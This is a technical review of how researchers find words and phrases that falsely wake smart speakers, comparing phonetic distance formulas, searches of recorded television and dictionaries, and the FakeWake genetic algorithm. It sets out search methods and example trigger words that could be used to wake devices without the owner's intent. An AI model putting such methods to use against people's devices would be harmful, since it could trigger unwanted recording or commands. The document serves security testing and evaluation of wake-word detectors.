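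In English, the main uncertainty is pronunciation. The formula takes phonemes as input, but Chen and colleagues searched through spellings, most of which appear in no dictionary. Software has to predict the phonemes for the formula, and the synthetic voice may pronounce the spelling differently. If it does, the dissimilarity value describes a sound that was never played. The most dissimilar fuzzy word for Apple's speaker, "hey sirr e", has a value of 0.37 and woke the speaker on all ten plays. But a voice that reads the final "e" as the name of the letter would say something very close to "Hey Siri".

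Using real words reduces this problem, but words like "tomato" can still cause it. The tester should at least listen to the finalists and write down the phonemes actually spoken before calculating the values to publish. None of the English formulas covers stress, speed or melody.

### Distances computed on the audio

The tester can also compute a distance from the recordings themselves, without guessing at pronunciation. One method is to reduce the recordings of the candidate and the wake word to acoustic features, stretch one in time until corresponding sounds line up, and add up the remaining differences. Another is to use a neural network trained on speech to map each recording to a point in space, as an embedding does for syllables. *How Does That Sound?* (2020) presents SpokenName2Vec, an algorithm of this general type that compares names using generated speech and deep learning.

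Audio distances could capture tone and stress, which the phoneme formulas miss. They would also capture irrelevant differences, such as a change of voice, so the tester would have to use the same voice for both recordings or average over several voices. If the tester computes the distance from mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which many detectors also use, sounds that fool the detector may tend to measure as close to the wake word even when people hear a clear difference.

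As a compromise, a recogniser could use forced alignment to score the candidate's recording against the phonemes of the wake word and against the candidate's own phonemes. A small difference between the two scores would mean that the recording is close to the wake word, however the tester spelled the candidate. Schönherr and colleagues used forced alignment only to obtain phoneme costs.

### A fixed minimum or a second objective

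The simplest way to use dissimilarity in a search is to set a minimum, discard every candidate below it, and look for the highest trigger rate among the rest. Schönherr and colleagues used a cruder filter, a list of two to six excluded words per wake word, which ruled out "computed" for "Computer" and "hay" for "Hey".

A minimum distance is easy to explain, but any particular value is hard to justify. At 0.30, "a lesson" would pass by plain edit distance and fail by both refined formulas. The effect of a minimum also depends on the length of the wake word. By plain edit distance, one substitution gives 0.33 for "Echo", which has three phonemes, but 0.17 for "Alexa". A minimum also gives the search no reason to go further once a candidate has passed, so the results tend to collect just above the limit. If the search builds new candidates from old ones, a minimum also removes candidates close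 to the wake word that might have led to ones both effective and dissimilar.

Chen and colleagues instead treated dissimilarity as a second objective alongside trigger rate. Their search keeps the candidates on the Pareto front, which are those for which no other candidate is at least as good on both objectives and strictly better on one. A word with a middling trigger rate can therefore survive if it is unusually dissimilar. They decided against a weighted sum of the two objectives, which would have required them to choose how much extra dissimilarity would make up for losing one wake in ten plays.

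The drawback is that the search also keeps near-copies of the wake word, because few candidates have a higher trigger rate. The 322 fuzzy words for AliGenie have a mean dissimilarity of only 2.37%. Errors in the formula also matter more than they would with a minimum dissimilarity, because the search favours differences that the formula overrates, such as a missing initial consonant.

A tester can combine the methods by searching with two objectives and applying a minimum distance only to the finished list of candidates. The tester can then change the minimum without playing more sounds to the detector, and people can help set it by listening to candidates above and below it.

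## Searching recorded media and dictionaries

A tester can find false triggers with simple searches. The tester can play hours of recorded speech to the device and note when it wakes, or rank the words in a dictionary by similarity to the wake word and play the most similar ones. A more complicated search is worth building only if it finds more false triggers in the same time or finds ones that these two miss.

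### Thirteen days of recordings

Schönherr and colleagues put together 13 samples of recorded speech, each 24 hours long. Five came from television series and four from American evening newscasts. The other four came from collections that researchers use to develop speech recognisers. Three of these collections contain recordings of people reading aloud, and the fourth, CHiME, contains recordings of dinner parties in people's homes.

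The team played each sample twice to all 11 speakers at once. When a speaker's lamp lit up, the program logged the position in the recording. It later played a ten-second clip, starting seven seconds before that point, ten times. Two people then reviewed the video of each wake that had recurred and discarded any in which someone said the wake word or a related word. The table shows the remaining wakes for the English wake words.

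| Wake word | Television (5 days) | News (4 days) | Read speech (3 days) | Dinner parties (1 day) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cortana" or "Hey Cortana" | 94 | 44 | 59 | 1 | 198 |
| "Alexa" | 31 | 22 | 46 | 1 | 100 |
| "Computer" | 31 | 9 | 37 | 3 | 80 |
| "Amazon" | 38 | 12 | 7 | 10 | 67 |
| "Echo" | 18 | 4 | 21 | 0 | 43 |
| "OK Google" or "Hey Google" | 3 | 2 | 11 | 7 | 23 |
| "Hey Siri" | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

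The study's text gives lower totals for most wake words, such as 57 for "Amazon", because it leaves out the dinner parties. That omission explains the whole difference in every row. The totals above cover the full 13 days.

Over 312 hours of sound, the speaker set to "Alexa" triggered falsely about once every three hours, and Apple's HomePod about once every 35 hours. Both figures leave out many weak triggers, because a sound was counted only if it woke the device at least once in two plays and then again in ten replays. A sound that wakes the device on 10% of plays has a 19% chance of passing the first test and a 65% chance of passing the second, so only about one in eight such sounds would be counted.

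The number of false triggers also depends heavily on the recording. The "Alexa" speaker had 12 false triggers during a day of CBS news and none during a day of ABC news. *The Simpsons* produced 13 for "Alexa" and none for "Computer", while *House of Cards* produced two for "Alexa" and 11 for "Computer". A single day of one programme is therefore too little to compare two devices, or two versions of the same device's software.

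Whether the voices were male or female made little difference. The "Alexa" speaker had 31 false triggers in two days of audiobooks read by women and 33 in two days read by men. Language mattered more. When the team played the same episodes of *Modern Family* in English and in German, with the speakers set to the matching language, "Computer" had nine false triggers in English and one in German. But German has its own problem phrases, such as "am Sonntag" (on Sunday), a common phrase in weather forecasts that the speakers tended to mistake for "Amazon".

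Many of the triggers sound like the wake word, such as "commuter" for "Computer" and "a city" for "Hey Siri". Others match only part of it, such as "Peter" and "Utah", which resemble the end of "Computer". Some triggers came from Dothraki, a language invented for *Game of Thrones*. Six hours of noise recordings without speech or music produced no triggers.

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues posted video examples on their project website and marked which ones also passed the cloud check. "A letter" passed as "Alexa", while "we like some privacy" woke the device but failed the cloud check. They warn that the examples may no longer work because manufacturers keep changing their models.

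### A second television study

Dubois and colleagues played 134 hours of television from 12 Netflix series, containing just over a million words of dialogue. They played all of it twice in Boston and twice in London. In Boston, the Invoke, a speaker with Microsoft's Cortana, had the most false triggers, at 54. A second-generation Echo Dot set to "Echo" had 53 and the HomePod had 51. Each triggered falsely about 0.4 times an hour. The study's abstract gives a rate of 0.95 an hour, but the team's website shows that this is the rate for the Google Home Mini during one series, *The West Wing*.

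In both studies, Cortana's speaker had the most false triggers, but many of the other results differed. The HomePod's hourly rate of false triggers was about 13 times as high in the Dubois study as in the Schönherr study. Among Amazon's wake words, "Alexa" had the most false triggers in the Schönherr study, but speakers set to "Alexa" were among those with the fewest in the Dubois study.

Different counting rules probably explain part of this. Only Schönherr and colleagues left out sounds that failed to wake the speaker again, and they found the HomePod's triggers less repeatable than those of Amazon's and Google's speakers. Dubois and colleagues excluded a wake only if the subtitles contained the exact wake word, so "Alexandria" counted as a false trigger for "Alexa", and "Siri" without "Hey" counted as one for the HomePod. The rooms, volumes and some of the speakers also differed. A buyer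 can't determine from such inconsistent evidence which of Amazon's wake words is safest.

Series with dense dialogue tended to cause more false triggers per hour. *Narcos* had the least dialogue per minute but the most false triggers per word, mainly during Spanish dialogue and unclear English. The triggers in London overlapped little with those in Boston. Differences between the rooms may explain some of that, but Schönherr and colleagues found separate detection models for American and British English on the Echo they opened. A list of triggers from one country may therefore be of little use in another.

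It can also be unclear which sound in recorded media woke the device. Dubois and colleagues identified the words from subtitles, which can appear earlier or later than the speech. Some of their examples have gaps, such as "okay … to go" for Google's speaker. A tester who needs the exact sound has to cut the clip into shorter pieces and play each one.

### Playing the nearest words

Testers who use a ranked dictionary know which words they are playing to the device. Schönherr and colleagues played 50,000 words in ten synthetic voices and counted a word as a trigger for a smart speaker if at least one of the ten versions woke it. They then used these triggers to test how well ranking works.

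The researchers compared the plain edit distance with two versions of their own. One used only the three fitted weights, and the full version also used the phoneme costs. To test the fitted weights on a new wake word, they used leave-one-out cross-validation. They fitted the weights to the triggers for eight wake words, sorted the dictionary by distance from the ninth, and counted the triggers among the 100 nearest words. They repeated this until each wake word had been left out once.

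| Wake word | Triggers kept for the test | Plain distance | Three weights | Full distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alexa" | 52 | 9 | 17 | 24 |
| "Computer" | 75 | 17 | 21 | 32 |
| "Echo" | 23 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| "Amazon" | 12 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| "OK Google" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Hey Google" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Hey Siri" | 7 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| "Hey Cortana" | 38 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| "Cortana" | 45 | 13 | 14 | 10 |

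Ranking words by distance finds many more triggers than choosing them at random. Even if all 826 triggers had been for "Alexa", 100 randomly chosen words would have contained fewer than two of them on average. The plain distance found nine, and the full distance found 24. Over all nine wake words, the plain distance found 56 triggers, the three weights found 70, and the full distance found 96.

The full distance found three fewer triggers than the plain one for "Cortana" in each row. Many words have the same plain distance, and the team filled the last places in a list by choosing randomly among ties, so a difference of three could be luck. The two rows also come from the same speaker, so they are not independent evidence. Still, the team found 14 triggers for "Cortana" using the three weights alone, so the loss came from the phoneme costs, which the team had measured on a general speech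 recogniser.

The gains for Amazon's wake words may be larger than a tester would get on another maker's device, because the team tested "Alexa" with weights they had fitted partly to "Computer", "Echo" and "Amazon" on the same model of speaker.

### How the filter flatters the ranking

For many wake words, the nearest 100 words include about half of the triggers that survived the team's filter, which removed those that no weights could place among the 500 nearest words. For "Alexa", for example, the full distance found 24 of 52. The "triggers kept" column in the table adds up to 255, the number that the filter left of the original 826, so these counts exclude the removed triggers.

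The team had good reasons to filter the triggers used for fitting. It wanted to model triggers that sound like the wake word, and two of the speakers each accept two wake words, so it was not always clear which one a trigger resembled. However, the filtered set is too easy a test of the ranking, because the team used the formula being tested to choose which triggers to leave out. The full distance found 38% of the 255 remaining triggers, but only 12% of the original 826.

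The filter has much less effect on the number of hits per 100 words played. A word among the nearest 100 is also among the nearest 500, so the filter should have kept it. A tester can therefore trust the result of 24 hits in 100 words for "Alexa" on that speaker, but not the claim that these are nearly half of its triggers. If the team used the full distance for the filter, the filter may also have removed some words that only the plain distance ranks highly, which would make the plain distance look worse than it is.

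The other 571 triggers are unexplained. Some may be words that resemble the wake word in a way the formula doesn't capture. Others may be chance wakes, since one wake in ten plays counted as a trigger and the study describes no replays of these words. With seven English-language smart speakers and 500,000 plays, there were 3.5 million chances for a wake. If each speaker woke at random once in 10,000 plays, chance alone would produce about 350 triggers.

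### Phrases from dinner conversations

Because a list of single words cannot contain a trigger that spans two words, Schönherr and colleagues also took sequences of one, two and three words from the transcripts of the CHiME dinner parties. For each wake word, they ranked the sequences by the full distance and played the 100 nearest sequences of each length in a synthetic voice.

Of the 2,700 sequences, 132 triggered the speaker. Two-word sequences produced the most hits, with 57, compared with 43 for single words and 32 for three-word sequences. The difference was largest for "Amazon", which was triggered by 11 two-word sequences but only two single words. The hits included "fresh parmesan" for "Amazon", "my cereal" for "Hey Siri" and "all acts of" for "Alexa". The overall yield was lower than with the dictionary, probably because dinner conversations contain far fewer different words, but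 every hit came from something people had actually said to each other.

The phrases also test two-word wake words more fairly than single words do, since a single word can hardly imitate two. Google's two wake words still produced only one trigger from 600 sequences, and "Hey Siri" produced four from 300. These results support the team's advice that makers choose two-word wake words. But length isn't the only factor, since "Echo" had fewer triggers than "Hey Cortana" in both the dictionary and the phrase test. Schönherr and colleagues suggest that the number of triggers depends on how far the wake word is from common words in the language.

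Siegert asked volunteers to record the 89 of the 132 phrases that were triggers for Amazon's wake words. The volunteers' recordings of 35 of these phrases woke the Echo Dot at least once. Single words such as "collects" and "gecko" generally worked better than three-word phrases. Volunteers whose recordings woke the device varied their pitch more than those whose recordings never did. The pattern was uneven, since pitch variation was greatest among people with only one or two wakes, but it suggests that testers should try more than one intonation.

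### Filtering by length alone

Mitev and colleagues used a looser filter to search for words that wake an Echo Dot set to "Alexa". They expected the detector to confuse words of similar structure, so they played words with five or six phonemes, whatever those phonemes were. They added some random words from another list. They found 89 triggers.

The trigger rates come from the last of several rounds and range from two wakes in ten plays to ten in ten. Some of the words, such as "alexia" and "olexa", clearly resemble the wake word. Others, including "hyper" (seven wakes in ten) and "barranca" (ten in ten), would probably rank far down a list sorted by distance. Mitev and colleagues do not report how many words they played, so their yield cannot be compared with that of the ranked dictionary.

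They measured how much each word differs from "Alexa" by counting the edits between their Metaphone codes, which are short and consist mostly of a word's consonants. The code for "Alexa" has only four letters, and 52 of the 89 words are at least three edits from it. The nine highest values, from five to eight edits, probably belong to the nine long words that begin with "electro", such as "electrotelegraphic". These words start much like "Alexa", but each further consonant adds an edit. The detector may well have triggered on the opening syllables before the voice had finished the word.

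Those nine words are too long to have passed the phoneme filter, so they must have come from the random list. Filtering by length therefore misses triggers that begin with the right sounds and then continue. A tester could catch these by also comparing the wake word with the beginning of each longer word.

The two teams found similar triggers. Mitev and colleagues found that "letter" woke the Echo Dot on six of ten plays, and Schönherr and colleagues found that "a letter" in *Game of Thrones* woke their speaker set to "Alexa". Mitev's team also lists "elector" and "electra", and Schönherr's lists "election". Since the teams used different equipment, these triggers are more likely to reflect the detector than the test setup.

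### The cost of playing everything

Playing 50,000 words in ten voices takes 500,000 plays. At three seconds each, that is 1.5 million seconds, or about 17 continuous days. Smart speakers with different wake words can be tested with the same plays, as in the Schönherr study. Three seconds is optimistic, and at the seven seconds per word that Mitev and colleagues assumed, the search would take about 40 days. They estimated a similar time for playing a dictionary of 470,000 words in just one voice and judged it impractical.

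| Search at three seconds per play | Plays | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 nearest words, ten voices | 1,000 | 50 minutes |
| 50,000 words, one voice | 50,000 | 1.7 days |
| 50,000 words, ten voices | 500,000 | 17 days |
| All pairs of 50,000 words, one voice | 2.5 billion | 238 years |

For "Alexa", the 50-minute search would have found 24 triggers. The 17-day search found those 24, another 28 that passed the filter, and an unknown number that failed it. Playing the recordings twice took 26 days and gave 100 triggers for "Alexa", all of which woke the speaker again in the replays.

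### Which search to use

Recorded media is the right choice for estimating how often a device will wake by mistake in a home. It contains real voices speaking ordinary sentences, and it can reveal triggers that nobody would think to list, such as the car horn in *The Simpsons*. The recordings should cover many programmes and resemble what people in that home hear. Playing recordings is a slow way to collect triggers, especially on a robust device. At the rate in the Schönherr study, the HomePod would produce one trigger for every 69 hours of playing.

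A ranked dictionary suits a tester who wants particular words quickly, for example to check a new wake word before release or to repeat the same test after a software update. If the wake word has two or more words, the list should contain phrases. The tester should rank the list by both the plain and the full distance and play the nearest entries from each ranking, because the Cortana results show that the full distance isn't always better. The second ranking adds less than an hour.

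Playing the whole dictionary makes sense when the tester needs to find triggers that a ranking by similarity to the wake word would miss. One voice and two days are enough for a first pass over 50,000 words, after which the tester replays every word that woke the device. A tester who plays only the top-ranked words will find only triggers that resemble the wake word, and may wrongly conclude that the device has no others.

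A list ranked by similarity to the wake word puts triggers that sound unlike it last, so it is a poor way to find them. An exhaustive search can find them among single words, but there are far too many phrases and invented words to play them all.

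## Searching by evolution

A genetic algorithm is a search method that builds new candidates from the best ones tested so far, loosely as breeding does. It suits invented words because there are too many to play them all. There are about 10.5 billion seven-character strings of letters and spaces, and playing each one once, at three seconds per play, would take almost 1,000 years. In FakeWake, Chen and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to look for words that often wake a smart speaker but sound unlike its wake word.

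They describe the steps in prose. As a program, the steps look roughly like this:

```
candidates = the wake word, similar words and random words
found = empty list

repeat until the search has run long enough:
    for each candidate:
        play it ten times and count the wakes
        calculate its dissimilarity from the wake word
        if it woke the device at least once, add it to found
    parents = candidates that no other candidate dominates
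    candidates = empty list
    while there are too few candidates:
        cross over two parents to make two children
        mutate the children
        discard invalid words and add the rest to candidates
```

Each pass through the outer loop is a generation. Crossover swaps parts of two words, and mutation changes single letters at random. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates.

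### Why there is no gradient to follow

A tester with white-box access can follow the gradient, which shows how much each small change to the sound would raise or lower the score. With decision-only access, the tester sees no score, and the trigger rate is a poor replacement. It takes ten plays to measure, moves in steps of ten percentage points, and is zero for almost every word that does not resemble the wake word. If a change to such a word leaves the rate at zero, the tester can't tell whether it helped.

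The tester could instead try every possible one-character change. A seven-character string has 7 × 26 = 182 such changes, and testing each one ten times takes 1,820 plays, or about an hour and a half, to choose a single change. A genetic algorithm needs fewer plays because it only compares candidates it has already played.

### The methods that Chen and colleagues rejected

Other search methods also work without gradients. Chen and colleagues rejected three of them by argument, without reporting trial runs.

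Simulated annealing keeps one candidate, changes it at random, and moves to the new version if it is better. It sometimes accepts a worse version too, less and less often as the search goes on, which helps it get out of dead ends. It ends with a single candidate, but the tester wants many words with different combinations of trigger rate and dissimilarity, and would need a separate run for each. This is a better objection to annealing than the one Chen and colleagues make, which is that it converges too slowly. They may be right, but a genetic algorithm loses one of its usual advantages here, because a computer can test a whole generation at once, while a tester with one smart speaker has to play the candidates one after another.

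Particle swarm optimisation moves a group of points through a space and pulls each one towards the best places that it and the group have found. Chen and colleagues object that the method needs positions, which words do not have. Their objection holds for the numbers they use to store letters, but not for every encoding. If "a" is 1 and "e" is 5, the point halfway between them is "c", which does not sound like a mixture of the two. For Mandarin, however, they already measure dissimilarity with an embedding that places syllable parts by their sound. A swarm could move through that space, with the program replacing each point by the nearest valid syllable.

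The third method, ant colony optimisation, builds paths through a network and makes the steps of good paths more likely to recur. Chen and colleagues consider it suitable only for problems that amount to finding a shortest path. But a word can also be treated as a path from one letter to the next, so the method could probably be adapted.

Comparing FakeWake with a much simpler search would have been more useful than any of these. The tester could make random changes to the wake word, play the results, and stop after the same number of plays as FakeWake. Without this comparison, nobody can tell how much crossover and selection contributed to FakeWake's results.

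### Storing English words as letters

A genetic algorithm needs every candidate in a fixed format that it can cut and recombine. Chen and colleagues tried phonemes, the natural choice for English since the detector reacts to sounds. They gave up because the synthetic voices read phoneme strings so mechanically that even the phonemes of the real wake words did not wake the devices. Some phoneme strings also have no obvious spelling.

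They therefore stored each candidate as a row of slots, each holding one of 27 values (a letter or a space). The row is generally 1.5 times as long as the wake word. The extra slots start out as spaces, so a word can grow when a mutation turns a space into a letter, or split into two words. For "Alexa", the formula gives 7.5 slots, but none of the published fuzzy words for it has more than seven characters, so the program seems to have rounded down.

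This limit excludes some known triggers. A search with seven slots cannot produce "barranca" or "a letter", which each have eight characters. Mitev and colleagues found that "barranca" woke an Echo Dot on all ten plays. Finding longer triggers requires more slots, and each added slot multiplies the number of possible strings by 27.

Searching by spelling also wastes plays. The program treats "ileksa", "ileqsa" and "ilexsa" as three candidates, but a synthetic voice probably pronounces them almost identically. All three woke the Echo Dot on all ten plays and count towards the total of 965 fuzzy words. A tester whose synthetic voice reads phonemes smoothly could avoid the problem by searching phonemes directly. Otherwise, the program can predict each candidate's phonemes before playing it and skip any pronunciation it has already tested.

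### Storing Mandarin words as numbers

For Mandarin, Chen and colleagues stored each syllable as three numbers, one for the initial consonant, one for the final and one for the tone. There are 24 options for the initial (23 consonants or none), 37 for the final and four for the tone. A four-syllable wake word therefore becomes 12 numbers.

Each syllable has 24 × 37 × 4 = 3,552 possible combinations, many of them invalid. "Xang" is impossible in any tone. "Jīng" exists, but no Chinese character is pronounced "jíng". The program discards such candidates, presumably because the synthetic voice can't read them. If a third of the combinations were valid, only about one random four-syllable word in 80 would be. Discarding the rest takes almost no time, because the program does it before playing them.

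The search for Baidu's speaker seems to have differed from this description, probably by varying only two syllables and repeating them. Baidu's wake word, "xiǎo dù xiǎo dù", repeats two syllables, and so do all 63 published fuzzy words for it. If the program had varied all four syllables freely, the list would almost certainly include words with a single changed tone, such as "xiǎo dú xiǎo dù", because "xiǎo dú xiǎo dú" woke the speaker on six of ten plays. Repeating two syllables leaves about 12.6 million combinations, compared with 159 trillion for four free syllables. Chen and colleagues suggest that the repetition in Baidu's wake word may protect it, because Baidu's speaker had the fewest fuzzy words of the four Chinese speakers. The smaller search space could also explain the low number.

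### The first population

The first generation contains the wake word, words similar to it and random words. TU Darmstadt's own account of the project, *Fake-Waking Voice Assistant*, also describes the search as starting from a known word such as "Alexa".

Chen and colleagues also tried starting with random words only. Most of these did not wake the device and died out in the first generation, which left few to breed from. If one random string in 1,000 woke the device, a first generation of 100 would contain no trigger in about 90% of runs. In those runs, every trigger rate would be zero and the candidates would differ only in how unlike the wake word they were. The search would therefore keep the string least like the wake word and move in the wrong direction.

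Starting near the wake word also limits which triggers the search finds. Each generation consists of small variations on the last, so the search mainly finds triggers connected to the wake word by a chain of other triggers. "Hyper", which woke the Echo Dot on seven of ten plays in the tests by Mitev and colleagues, may have no such chain leading to it. A tester can give the program several starting points by including triggers from an earlier dictionary search in the first generation.

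### Which candidates survive

The standard definition of dominance has two parts. Candidate *y* dominates candidate *x* if

*f*ᵢ(*x*) ≤ *f*ᵢ(*y*) for every objective *i*, and *f*ⱼ(*x*) < *f*ⱼ(*y*) for at least one objective *j*

The two objectives are trigger rate and dissimilarity. Under the formula in FakeWake, one word dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives. The formula omits the requirement that it also be strictly better on at least one. Taken literally, every word therefore dominates itself, and none survives. Even if the program never compares a word with itself, two words with identical values would eliminate each other.

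Chen and colleagues' verbal explanation has the opposite fault. Under it, a word survives unless another word has both a higher trigger rate and a larger dissimilarity. A word that wakes the device all ten times it is played would therefore always survive, however close it is to the wake word, because no other word can have a higher trigger rate.

These differences matter because ties are common. Playing a word ten times can give only 11 different trigger rates. Under the standard definition, only the most dissimilar word at each rate can be on the Pareto front, so the front has at most 11 words unless some tie on both objectives. Under the looser definition given in words, it could have hundreds. Chen and colleagues do not specify which definition their program used.

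The published lists are not Pareto fronts under either definition, because they contain words that woke the device once in ten plays and have a dissimilarity close to zero. The lists probably include every word that woke the device at any point in the search, which is why the pseudocode above has a list called "found".

### One generation worked through

The table shows five candidates for "Alexa" with invented results.

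| Candidate | Wakes in ten plays | Dissimilarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| alexa | 10 | 0.00 | Survives |
| alessa | 8 | 0.10 | Survives |
| olekta | 6 | 0.30 | Survives |
| alemda | 5 | 0.20 | Dominated by "olekta" |
| vurpish | 0 | 0.85 | Removed because it never woke the device |

"Olekta" has a higher trigger rate than "alemda" and is also more dissimilar, so the program removes "alemda". Nothing dominates "vurpish", because no other candidate is as dissimilar. The program therefore needs another rule to remove candidates that never wake the detector. Chen and colleagues' program probably had such a rule, since they report that most random words were eliminated in the first generation.

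A weighted sum would never rank "alessa" first, even though no other candidate is better on both objectives. Suppose the program multiplied the trigger rate by a weight *w* and the dissimilarity by 1 − *w*, and added the two. "Alessa" would score higher than "alexa" only if *w* were below 1/3 and higher than "olekta" only if *w* were above 1/2, and no weight satisfies both conditions.

Next, the program crosses over two of the survivors, here "alessa" and "olekta". It cuts both after the fourth slot and swaps the ends. The dots stand for spaces.

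```
parents:    a l e s | s a ·      o l e k | t a ·
children:   a l e s   t a ·      o l e k   s a ·
mutation:   (no change)          o l e k   s a r
```

The children are "alesta" and "oleksa". A mutation then turns the last space of "oleksa" into an "r", giving "oleksar". The program plays each child ten times. Suppose "alesta" wakes the device three times and has a dissimilarity of 0.15, and "oleksar" wakes it nine times and has a dissimilarity of 0.33. If the parents are still in the comparison, "oleksar" dominates "alesta", "alessa" and "olekta", and only "alexa" survives alongside it.

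In two generations, the search has found a better word than any it started with except the wake word itself, but it has only two parents left. Most children of so few parents will resemble each other. NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that Deb and colleagues published in 2002 and that Chen and colleagues cite, reduces this problem. It takes the Pareto front as parents, then the front of the remaining candidates, and so on until it has enough. If it needs only part of a front, it selects the candidates with the fewest others near them. The description of FakeWake mentions only the first front.

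### The settings

The FakeWake preprint does not give the population size or the number of generations. Mitev (2025), a co-author of FakeWake, reprints the later conference version in *Information Leakage Attacks and Defenses in the IoT Domain*. That version adds a crossover rate of 1 and a mutation rate of 0.1. Mitev writes that the program continued until the population was "sufficiently evolved", which is too vague for another tester to apply.

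A crossover rate of 1 normally means that every child comes from two parents and that no parent passes unchanged into the next generation. Good words can then disappear from the population unless the program saves them separately. The 10% mutation rate could apply to each slot or to the whole word. If it applies to each slot of a seven-slot word, about half of the children have at least one mutation, compared with one in ten if it applies to the whole word.

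Mitev lists a third way to make new words, recombination, which rearranges the parts of a single survivor. For a Mandarin word, this could mean swapping two syllables.

Readers need the population size and the number of generations to work out how many candidates the program played and rejected. To let others repeat a search, a tester should report both numbers, along with the total number of plays, the stopping rule and the random seed, a number that lets a program repeat the same random choices.

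### How a search goes wrong

The most common failure is probably that the search converges on the wake word. The wake word nearly always has one of the highest trigger rates, so it stays among the parents, and its children are mostly respellings that also score well. A sign of this is that the average dissimilarity falls from one generation to the next while the trigger rate rises. For example, the published list of 965 fuzzy words from the search for AliGenie includes the wake word itself, "tiān māo jīng líng", so at least one of them isn't a false trigger. Removing the wake word from the parents after the first generation helps, as does skipping pronunciations that the program has already played.

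Lucky candidates cause a less obvious failure. Suppose the first generation includes 200 random words that each wake the device on 0.5% of plays. About ten of them will wake it at least once in ten plays. The most dissimilar of these joins the Pareto front with a trigger rate of 10% and keeps producing children until another word beats it on one measure and at least matches it on the other. Two signs of a lucky survivor are that its children almost never wake the device and that its own trigger rate drops to zero on fresh plays.

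Luck also affects comparisons between candidates with similar trigger rates. If "olekta" and "alemda" both had a true rate of 55%, "alemda" would get more wakes than "olekta" in about four out of ten comparisons, and would then survive. Playing the survivors again in every generation and comparing them on all their plays so far remedies both problems. A word that has survived three generations will then have been played 30 times.

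When a string is unpronounceable, the synthetic voice may spell it out, skip letters or produce a rough approximation. One published fuzzy word for the Echo Dot, "ulzxsw", has a dissimilarity of only 0.09 from "Alexa", which is implausible given the spelling and suggests that the predicted phonemes were wrong. The tester can catch many such cases automatically, because a recording of spelled-out letters is much longer than one of an ordinary word, but has to listen for the rest.

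A fault in the test setup does more damage in an evolutionary search than in a dictionary search, where the tester can replay the affected words later. If the device crashes during an evolutionary search, the program discards the whole generation or breeds from the wrong candidates. It should therefore run control plays before it selects the parents, and repeat the generation if the device does not respond to them.

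### Four hours and thirteen days

In the preprint, Chen and colleagues claim they found the 965 fuzzy words "within 4 hours instead of 13 days". In the conference version, they compare the same result with the 194 fuzzy words that Schönherr and colleagues found in 13 days. Both comparisons make the evolutionary search look far faster.

The four hours are hard to interpret, because one setup could not have fitted even the plays of the accepted words into that time. Mitev says he tested the English-language speakers, while Chen, Bai and Wang tested the Chinese ones. Mitev worked in Darmstadt and the others in Hangzhou, so there were probably at least two setups. The table shows how much time each interpretation allows per play if the program never rejected a candidate.

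| Meaning of "4 hours" | Accepted words | Plays | Seconds per play |
|---|---|---|---|
| One setup for all eight speakers | 965 | 9,650 | 1.5 |
| Two setups: the Chinese speakers | 577 | 5,770 | 2.5 |
| Two setups: the English speakers | 388 | 3,880 | 3.7 |
| Each speaker separately: AliGenie | 322 | 3,220 | 4.5 |

Only the last interpretation leaves a realistic amount of time. At three seconds per play, four hours are enough for 480 candidates, so two thirds of AliGenie's candidates would have had to wake the speaker. This is possible because most of its fuzzy words barely differ from the wake word. If the four hours apply to each speaker, the whole search took 32 hours of playing time.

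Schönherr and colleagues played 13 days of recorded media to find out how often everyday sound wakes a smart speaker. Such a study has to include long stretches of ordinary speech that trigger nothing, because the time without false triggers is part of the result. The researchers were not trying to collect as many words as possible, so the 13 days are the wrong comparison.

The dictionary search in the same study comes closer to matching evolution. Playing the 500 words nearest to "Alexa" in ten voices would take just over four hours at three seconds per play. This would have found at most 52 triggers, since only that many ranked among the nearest 500 under any set of weights. Chen and colleagues report 127 fuzzy words for the Amazon Echo. Evolution seems to find more than twice as many in the same time, although the two studies used different speakers and many of the 127 are respellings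 that sound alike. This advantage is much smaller than comparing four hours with 13 days suggests.

A fair comparison would run both searches on the same device with the same number of plays. It would count distinct pronunciations instead of spellings, replay each one to confirm that it triggers the detector, and include only those that differ from the wake word by a minimum amount. The last condition matters most because finding words unlike the wake word is the main reason to use an evolutionary search.

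### Other searches with invented words

Testers used invented words before FakeWake. *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant* (2018) reports 15 nonsense phrases that triggered the assistant in place of "Hey Google" when fed to it as audio files. The researchers then combined each phrase with each of 15 nonsense commands and played them over the air, where only four of the 225 combinations worked. This test was stricter because both the phrase and the command had to succeed, but the drop is a good reason to measure trigger rates over the air from the start.

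*A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) also used a genetic algorithm, this time to invent words that would wake four assistants when spoken in a standard male voice. The most effective words woke Alexa, Google's assistant and Siri on every play, and Samsung's Bixby on 70% of plays. But the successful words sounded so much like the real wake words that people might have confused them too. A search produces such words when it converges on the wake word itself, and even a 100% trigger rate does not show whether this has happened. Alexa was the easiest to wake, which the survey attributes to its short wake word. Google's and Apple's two-word wake words were harder to trigger falsely.

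A tester can also predict confusable words without playing anything. *A Theoretical Framework for Acoustic Neighbor Embeddings* (2024) uses a model of how words sound to estimate how often speech would be mistaken for each of five hypothetical wake words. It warns that a real detector's behaviour depends heavily on its structure and training data. The ranking of two of the five words also changed with the settings. Such predictions can't replace plays on the device, but they need no plays themselves, so they are a useful source of similar words for the first generation.

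## Trigger rate against dissimilarity in the published results

Chen and colleagues ran their evolutionary search on eight smart speakers, four with English wake words and four with Mandarin. They published every fuzzy word with its trigger rate and dissimilarity. The last three columns of the table show how many words woke the speaker, out of ten plays, one to three times, four to seven times, and eight to ten times.

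| Speaker | Wake word | Fuzzy words | Mean dissimilarity | 1–3 wakes | 4–7 wakes | 8–10 wakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple HomePod | "Hey Siri" | 52 | 9.92% | 8 | 20 | 24 |
| Baidu | "xiǎo dù xiǎo dù" | 63 | 5.35% | 31 | 26 | 6 |
| Google Nest Mini | "Hey Google" | 79 | 11.98% | 12 | 27 | 40 |
| Tencent | "jiǔ sì èr líng" | 84 | 2.66% | 32 | 17 | 35 |
| Xiaomi | "xiǎo ài tóng xué" | 108 | 6.26% | 19 | 10 | 79 |
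| Amazon Echo | "Alexa" | 127 | 15.28% | 9 | 45 | 73 |
| Amazon Echo Dot | "Alexa" | 130 | 15.29% | 14 | 31 | 85 |
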